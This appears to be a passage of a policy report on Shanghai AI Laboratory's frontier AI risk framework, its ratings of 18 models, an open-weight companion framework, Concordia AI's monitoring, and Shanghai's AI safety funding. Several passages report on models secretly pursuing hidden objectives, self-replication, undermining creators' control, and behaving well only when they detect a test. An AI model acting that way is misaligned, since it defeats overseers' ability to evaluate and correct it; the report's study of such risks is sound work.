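The researchers give a model a colour in each area by comparing its results with that area's yellow and red lines. Some areas combine two kinds of result. The biological and chemical tests, for example, measure both what a model knows and how often it refuses to share it, since a knowledgeable model that refuses is less dangerous than one that answers. Collusion has no colour because it is a systemic risk, which depends on more than the capability of a single model.

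However, a score describes only the model, while two of the three parts of E-T-C analysis, the environment and the threat source, lie outside it. The colour therefore depends partly on assumptions about who will use the model and where. Some developers avoid this step by setting a limit on the score. One company assessed by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, promises that its models will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biological and chemical queries. Outsiders can check such a rule more easily, but it covers only what its test measures.

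### How much the ratings establish

None of the 18 models crossed a red line, but the laboratory went too far in stating this finding for "all recent frontier AI models". It tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the larger Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it compared SafeWork-R1 with both larger models that same month. A study of whether the most capable models have reached a dangerous level should test those models first.

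The biological and chemical result also falls short of a rating. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said they would need detailed threat modelling to claim more. This leaves open what the developer should do, but a cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow until someone shows otherwise.

The persuasion rating probably overstates the danger, because the experiment counts a large shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation" even if the model used good evidence to correct a false belief. To isolate manipulation, a test would have to compare shifts towards true and false beliefs, or check whether people still endorsed the change after learning how the model had persuaded them.

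The experiment on uncontrolled AI research looked for models that appear to follow their assigned objective while secretly pursuing another. Despite what the label might suggest, it did not measure whether a model can improve AI systems by itself. A green rating is therefore mildly reassuring about deception, but it is not evidence about a model's research ability.

Other results are more worrying than the colours suggest. Newer models had gradually lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. This decline supports Zhou's claim that safety lags behind capability, for which his 2024 speech gave no measurements. The yellow ratings for deception and self-replication were concentrated among reasoning models, the type that developers were then moving towards. In the same week, researchers from the laboratory joined Chinese and Western scientists in signing the Shanghai Consensus.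 Concordia AI quotes the statement as warning that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

### Version 1.5 and Framework 2.0

Version 1.5 of the study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), came out in February 2026. It has more complex cyber scenarios and tests how well newly released models persuade other models. For uncontrolled AI research, it now examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. This is a realistic concern because developers increasingly let agents do both, but the change of focus means that the old and new results under this heading are not comparable. The laboratory also went beyond analysis by proposing and testing ways to reduce the risks.

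The update did not cover biological and chemical risks, the area where the first study left its most serious question open. The laboratory has also released DeepSight, a pair of tools that let other developers run more than 25 sets of safety tests, including those used in the framework studies, and then look for the causes of a failure.

The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it keeps the six steps and the two kinds of line. The new version specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Many of its protocols assume that the developer keeps control of the model after release and can monitor its use, block a user or withdraw the model.

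That assumption fails for open-weight models, including most of those the laboratory tested and most of its own. Under the original rules, a model in the yellow zone for persuasion needs controlled deployment, but nobody can control the deployment of a model that anyone can download. Concordia AI therefore wrote a companion framework for open-weight models, published in November 2026, with the Chinese developer Z.AI. The companion keeps the three zones but changes what they require:

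- A green model can have a full open release only if the risk stays acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards.
- For a yellow model, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or by offering the model only through its own service.
- For a red model, the developer suspends release. If a model turns out to be red after release, other parties, such as the websites that host it, have to limit the damage.

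Tse and colleagues also argue that thresholds should be lower for open models. An ordinary user may not be able to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can remove them and publish the modified model for everyone else. A developer should therefore judge an open model by the most a well-resourced group could make it do.

Tse and colleagues report that removing dangerous material before a model's main training is among the most durable defences, and resists later tampering far better than safety training added afterwards. SafeWork-R1's safety came entirely from further training of a finished Alibaba model. This safeguard is inherent in the laboratory's sense because it is built into the model's weights, but later training can undo safeguards of this kind.

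The companion adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, to the E-T-C analysis. A country with good cyber defences and strict checks on synthetic DNA orders can absorb more risk, so the same model might be acceptable there but not elsewhere. This is a sensible account of risk, but it makes a threshold harder to enforce, because a developer accused of crossing it can reply that society has become more resilient. An open release also reaches every country at once, including the least prepared.

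Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the companion because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This choice is questionable because a model needs its own weights to copy itself to another machine, and open release lets any system with an internet connection download them. A developer also cannot withdraw an openly released model that later proves hard to control.

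### Concordia AI's monitoring

The laboratory's 2025 ratings are a poor guide to models released since. Concordia AI runs a separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that tracks changes over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 leading developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that the platform was built because developers' assessments of their own models follow no common standard and lack independent verification, while one-off outside tests do not show trends.

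By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026 and reported in its August update that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The risk index can rise even as safeguards improve if the index also reflects what models can do. For example, if a model's dangerous capability triples while the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards falls by a third, the overall risk, taken as the product of the two, doubles. Some of the reported rise could also come from the new version of the platform, if Concordia AI changed its tests or scoring.

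The news makes the laboratory's finding that no model had crossed the framework's red lines look dated. It does not directly contradict the finding, because crossing this threshold does not necessarily mean crossing a red line. In July 2025 the laboratory rated every model green for cyber offence and gave yellow ratings mainly for persuasion. A year later, its co-author on the framework reported a sharp rise in risk across the field.

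### Who would stop a release?

The laboratory develops models, helps write the thresholds and runs the tests. This gives it a reason to be lenient, because a strict threshold or a hard test might delay one of its own releases. The 2025 study could not show whether the laboratory is lenient with its own models, because none of the 18 models tested was its own. The obvious one to test next is Intern-S1-Pro, the trillion-parameter science model that the laboratory released openly in 2026, because scientific ability makes biological and chemical risks hard to rule out.

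In the laboratory's defence, few organisations have both the expertise and the computing power for such tests, and developers in other countries also write and apply their own thresholds. The laboratory publishes its methods, and DeepSight lets outsiders repeat part of the work. Concordia AI's platform is a further check because Concordia AI does not develop frontier models, but it is only a partial one because Concordia AI helped write the framework. A regulator or institute that did neither would be better placed to say whether a model had crossed a line.

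Thresholds that differ between companies make that job harder. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that these differences make it harder for outsiders to verify that a threshold has been crossed and may produce a race to the bottom. A shared framework could help if several developers adopted the same thresholds. According to Zhou's page at Tsinghua, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the study by Chen and colleagues, but the page does not name any.

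The framework is also voluntary. Chinese officials have praised the thinking behind it, but their praise creates no duty to suspend a model. At WAIC 2025, Huo Fupeng, of the state planning agency, cited the laboratory's 45-degree law as a leading domestic example. A voluntary framework is still better than none, and it gives critics a published standard to hold a developer to. Three of the companies that the Future of Life Institute rated in 2025 had no framework.

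No public evidence shows that any developer, including the laboratory, has held back a model because of the framework. The closest case is Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, where the same abilities could serve both attackers and defenders, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The companion framework recommends this approach for a yellow model, and Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example. But the release came three months before the companion, and they do not credit either framework with the decision. Z.AI later co-wrote the companion, so its practice may have shaped the rules as much as the other way round. The case at least shows that a Chinese developer can delay an open release for safety reasons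 and still complete it.

### Safety that continues after training

The laboratory has also kept working towards "Make Safe AI", its goal of building systems that are safe by design. At WAIC 2025 Zhou proposed a scale from L1 to L5 that pairs levels of general AI with safety standards. A system at L4, which he called "Architect", would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and would need an evolving ability to reflect on its own conduct. The scale ties the top layer of the Causal Ladder to a level of capability, but it does not include a method for building such reflection. Another of the four SafeWork projects, SafeWork-V1, applies formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, to code that AI agents write. Such proofs are strong evidence about a program, but they depend on people having specified the right properties.

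The position paper *R²AI* (2025) proposes a broader approach called "safe-by-coevolution", in which safety continues to develop as the system and its surroundings change. R²AI stands for "resistant and resilient" AI, meaning AI that is resistant to known threats and resilient to unforeseen ones. The paper proposes this approach because safety training that ends when a model is released can deal with known threats but cannot adapt to unforeseen ones.

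The design uses psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A fast safe model reacts to dangers in real time, while a slow safe model reasons about possible consequences. If someone asked an AI agent to send a company's passwords to a stranger, the fast model could block the request at once. An unusual series of harmless-looking changes to the company's network might need the slow model, which could work out what the changes would lead to.

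Both models would train against a "Safety Wind Tunnel", a simulated setting where the system faces deliberate attacks and further checks establish whether it can withstand them. The fourth component, an external environment, exposes the system to varied and realistic situations. Failures in either setting are used to improve the system.

The paper's aim is to sustain safety in open, changing environments. One way to see what this would take is to set it out as a proof by induction, which establishes a statement for every step of a sequence by proving it for the first step and then showing that each step carries it to the next. For a system that goes through repeated updates, such a proof would run:

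1. The system is safe at the start.
2. If it is safe after *n* updates, it is still safe after *n* + 1.
3. It is therefore safe after any number of updates.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the second premise, that every update preserves safety. In practice, this means the checks must catch every dangerous change before it takes effect. If very reliable checks gave each update a 99% chance of preserving safety, independently of the others, the chance that the system is still safe after 100 updates would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per update, it would be about 90%, which is still low for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

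A wind tunnel would have difficulty providing that reliability because it can test only the attacks that people or models come up with. An aircraft also can't detect that it is in a tunnel, whereas Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass every check, so the induction would fail at a step that looked sound. The design could still help developers find and fix failures faster than attackers can exploit them, which would be valuable even without a guarantee.

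In July 2026, two years after he proposed the AI-45° Law, Zhou compared development and safety to climbing a mountain. A climber can stop or turn back when conditions get worse, and under the framework, developers should do the same in the yellow and red zones. The comparison holds only until release for a laboratory that publishes its models openly, because it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

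## Who pays, how much, and how this fits China's safety spending

The Shanghai city government funds the laboratory, but the budgets of the city's two main commissions for science and industry do not show how much the city pays. The most detailed figures come from a 2025 grant programme that the laboratory helps run for other institutions. The programme offered up to 19 million yuan, of which at most 2 million (about $280,000) was for the one technical topic it presented as a safety topic.

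### City money and possible national money

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, published in October 2024, cites an action plan for AI algorithms covering 2021 to 2023 as its evidence that Shanghai funds the laboratory, but gives no amount. Four city commissions, responsible for the economy, development and reform, education, and science, issued the plan in July 2021.

The laboratory may receive national funding. Some unofficial Chinese sources call it a "national laboratory", an elite rank that would probably bring money from the central government. The laboratory calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute", a similar-sounding term that does not confirm it holds that rank.

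Companies may also bear some of the cost. SenseTime developed InternLM2 with the laboratory, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the two share some staff, but neither fact shows that SenseTime pays for any of the laboratory's work.

Anyone tracing the money also has to search for the laboratory under more than one name. For example, it appears as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center in the list of organisations drafting a guide to testing multimodal models.

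### What the city budgets show

The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission (上海市科学技术委员会) runs the grant programme with the laboratory. Its 2025 departmental budget (*上海市2025年市级部门预算*) is 7.18 billion yuan, of which the city treasury provides 6.16 billion. The treasury's contribution rose by about 13% from 2024, mainly because a government reorganisation changed the commission's responsibilities.

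This budget covers 27 units, including the commission's own offices. The laboratory is not among them under either of its names, so outsiders cannot use the commission's budgets to follow its funding from year to year. They can follow some of the funding for another research institute, the Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Technology, whose three research platforms had about 11.5 million yuan in 2025 and 5.2 million in 2026.

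The commission could still be paying the laboratory, because most of its spending has no named recipient. Three budget lines, for high-technology research, special basic research and special technical foundations, add up to 3.97 billion yuan, or 55% of the total. The commission set performance targets for 174 projects in 2025 but published descriptions of only 29. Those descriptions cover roughly a tenth of the project money, and much of that tenth goes to running and renovating the city's science museums. None of the descriptions mentions the laboratory, but this is weak evidence that the commission doesn't fund it, because they cover so little of the money.

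The commission's *上海市2026年市级部门预算* (departmental budget for 2026) has the same problem. It totals 7.58 billion yuan, including 6.26 billion from the treasury, and the laboratory is again not among the 27 units. The same three budget lines now total 4.03 billion. One smaller project pays for reviews of "commissioned tasks" involving national laboratories in Shanghai, but the budget doesn't name the laboratories. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory does have national laboratory status, some city money could reach it through this work, but that is a guess.

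The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会) is another possible source of the funding. It leads the city's AI development, including the supply of computing power and training data, and was one of the four commissions behind the 2021 plan. Its *上海市2025年市级部门预算* (departmental budget for 2025) totals 4.70 billion yuan and covers 14 units, none of which is the laboratory. About 3.37 billion yuan goes to "industrial development", but the commission is also responsible for semiconductors, cars, aircraft and new materials. The funding could equally come from the other two commissions behind the plan or directly from the treasury.

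There is therefore good evidence that the city funds the laboratory, but the amount and how it is paid are unknown. These budgets are consistent with either a small annual grant or one of a billion yuan.

### The 2025 grant programme

On 30 April 2025 the science commission and the laboratory invited proposals for basic research on large models. The commission's guidelines for the programme's first round, *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), let any organisation registered in Shanghai apply. They listed nine technical topics and offered 500,000 yuan each to at most two projects per topic. They also offered up to 250,000 yuan each for at most three studies of how well the programme was managed.

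The laboratory has unusual control over this money. Applicants delivered their proposals to its offices, and each winning team had to agree with it on the form of the results, the targets and the method of evaluation, or lose its grant. Project budgets had to follow the laboratory's rules for basic research funds. NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025), a notice to the university's researchers, lists only the commission as sponsor. Most likely, the commission provides the money and the laboratory administers it, possibly after receiving it from the commission.

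These grants mostly pay for work outside Shanghai AI Laboratory. The commission's *2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项（第一批）立项清单* (list of projects approved in the first round) contains 21 awards. The first nine all went to other institutions, including five to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its industrial research institute and two to Fudan University. The call allowed at most 21 awards, so the first phase probably cost close to the full 9.75 million yuan.

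Only one of the nine technical topics is framed as safety. It covers methods for detecting AI-generated text, images and other media, even when someone is trying to evade detection, and for tracing the content to the model that made it. A second topic, related to safety but not framed that way, covers models whose answers can be traced to their sources, which would make errors easier to find and the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

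A project that earned an "excellent" rating could qualify for a second phase, with a limit of one project per topic. The second phase is worth 1 million yuan for a technical project and 250,000 for a management study. The most that each part of the programme could receive is therefore:

| Part of the programme | First phase (million yuan) | Second phase (million yuan) | Maximum (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
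| Detecting AI-generated content | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Models with traceable answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Seven other technical topics | 7.00 | 7.00 | 14.00 |
| Management studies | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total | 9.75 | 9.25 | 19.00 |

Safety's share is about 11% if only the detection topic counts, or 21% if the traceable models topic counts too. Neither topic deals directly with the dangers covered by the laboratory's red lines, such as self-replication or help with biological weapons. Detecting fakes helps against fraud and disinformation, but it would not show whether a model was deceiving its developers.

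Some of the other topics could make the laboratory's safety work harder. One is on models that keep evolving by themselves as their surroundings change, and on several models that evolve together. Another is on agents that plan long tasks with "a higher level of autonomy". The laboratory's first red line forbids a system from improving itself without human approval. Research on self-evolving models need not cross that line, since people can approve each change. Applicants had to assess the ethical risks of their projects, but the descriptions of these two topics include no request for safety tests. Under Zhou's AI-45° Law, safety should keep pace with capability.

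### The size of the grants

A grant of 500,000 yuan can support a small university team for a year, but it can't pay for training a large model. If renting one AI processor costs 10 yuan an hour, the whole grant would buy 50,000 processor-hours. That is about four days on the 512 processors the laboratory used to test SafeWork-T1.

The same commission pays more for some other AI research. Another 2025 call, *关于发布2025年度关键技术研发计划“新一代信息技术”项目申报指南的通知* (2025) (guidelines for research projects in information technology), offers up to 2 million yuan for a single two-year project, as much as all the detection projects together could receive over both phases. The project is to write a library of basic mathematical operations for scientific computing on Chinese-made graphics processors. If a company leads it, the company must also contribute at least two yuan for every yuan of the grant, so a project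 with the full grant would have at least 6 million yuan in total.

This comparison is limited because one programme pays for early ideas and the other for software that people can use. The first phase of the large-model programme was also only about 0.14% of the commission's 2025 budget. Its mix of topics shows what the commission and the laboratory wanted from one small programme. The 11% does not measure the share of its own budget that the laboratory spends on safety, which might be far larger, or smaller.

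### Other state-backed safety work

Several other state-backed Chinese institutions work on AI safety, most of them alongside other work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) develops large models and runs its own testing platform, FlagEval. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, its main contribution to safety is bringing people together, through the safety forums at its annual conference and its part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

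Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, backed by the city and Guangdong province, mainly supplies computing power. It provided the processors for two of China's most advanced models of 2021. Its director, Gao Wen, has written about people losing control of AI, and its researchers have published on alignment and on watermarks for AI models. It also has close links to the Chinese military and trains people in cyber offence and defence, which makes it a difficult partner for foreign safety institutes.

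The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is closer to an independent tester. It has evaluated other organisations' AI since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform tests models for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". It also appears to check for "appeals for rights" in a model's answers, which may reflect concern about loss of control.

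This range of subjects makes any total for Chinese "safety spending" hard to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official standards for AI *anquan* cover political control of what models write as well as privacy and bias. A large *anquan* budget might pay for very little work on the severe risks in the laboratory's framework, and interpretability projects that could help with those risks might not be labelled *anquan*.

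The city and Shanghai AI Laboratory announced the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory in July 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes it as the name of a collaboration between the two, so it may not have its own budget. The name may refer to work that Shanghai AI Laboratory already does, with or without extra money from the city.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), established in February 2025, is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, BAAI and CAICT, rather than a new government agency. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact and lets its members coordinate their research and advice. Most of its capacity to test models belongs to those members, so adding its resources to theirs would count many of the same people and computers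 twice.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also has influence through its work on industry standards, which cost the state little and can change more models than a research grant can if large companies adopt them. It leads a working group on safety evaluation within an industry association that China's internet regulator manages. The 16 organisations in the group include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba's cloud business, BAAI and several universities. Through the group, the laboratory has worked on standards for testing generative AI and protecting personal information. It drafted the guide to testing multimodal models with SenseTime's Shanghai subsidiary, a city testing centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

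### Real capacity and a small share

One reading of this record is that the Chinese state is building real capacity for AI safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory has released SafeWork-R1, tested other developers' models and published two versions of its risk framework. Such work needs specialists, computing power and several years of support, regardless of what the budgets show. The laboratory's connections to regulators and large companies also give it a way to get its methods used, which most academic groups lack.

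The other reading is that safety remains a small part of institutions that the state funds to develop AI. OpenCompass, Shanghai AI Laboratory's widely used testing platform, mainly measures how capable models are. In 2024 its GitHub page listed six safety benchmarks, including tests for social bias and for repeating common falsehoods. OpenEGLab, a governance platform the laboratory launched in 2022, had little visible activity in 2024, which suggests support for such projects does not always last.

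Both readings can be true. For example, a laboratory that spent 50 million yuan of a 1 billion yuan budget on safety could employ a large safety team with only 5% of its money. The laboratory's published work supports the first reading well. The second is probable, given the laboratory's aims and the choice of topics in the grant programme, but confirming it would require knowing how the laboratory divides its staff and computing power.

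The share matters because Zhou himself complained in 2024 that safety received too little investment compared with capability. The laboratory could support that argument by publishing the share of its computing power that goes to safety. That figure would reveal less to competitors than a full budget, and outsiders could compare it from year to year.

The Chinese experts Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University helped write *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 *Science* article that called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. By that standard, the large-model programme would have set aside about 6.3 million of its 19 million yuan, three times the maximum for the detection topic. Even if traceable models counted as safety research, the programme would fall more than 2 million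 yuan short.

A fixed share is a crude rule, since a developer can relabel ordinary quality control as safety, and some valuable safety research is cheap. But it is easier to check than a 45-degree line, because both amounts being compared are in yuan.
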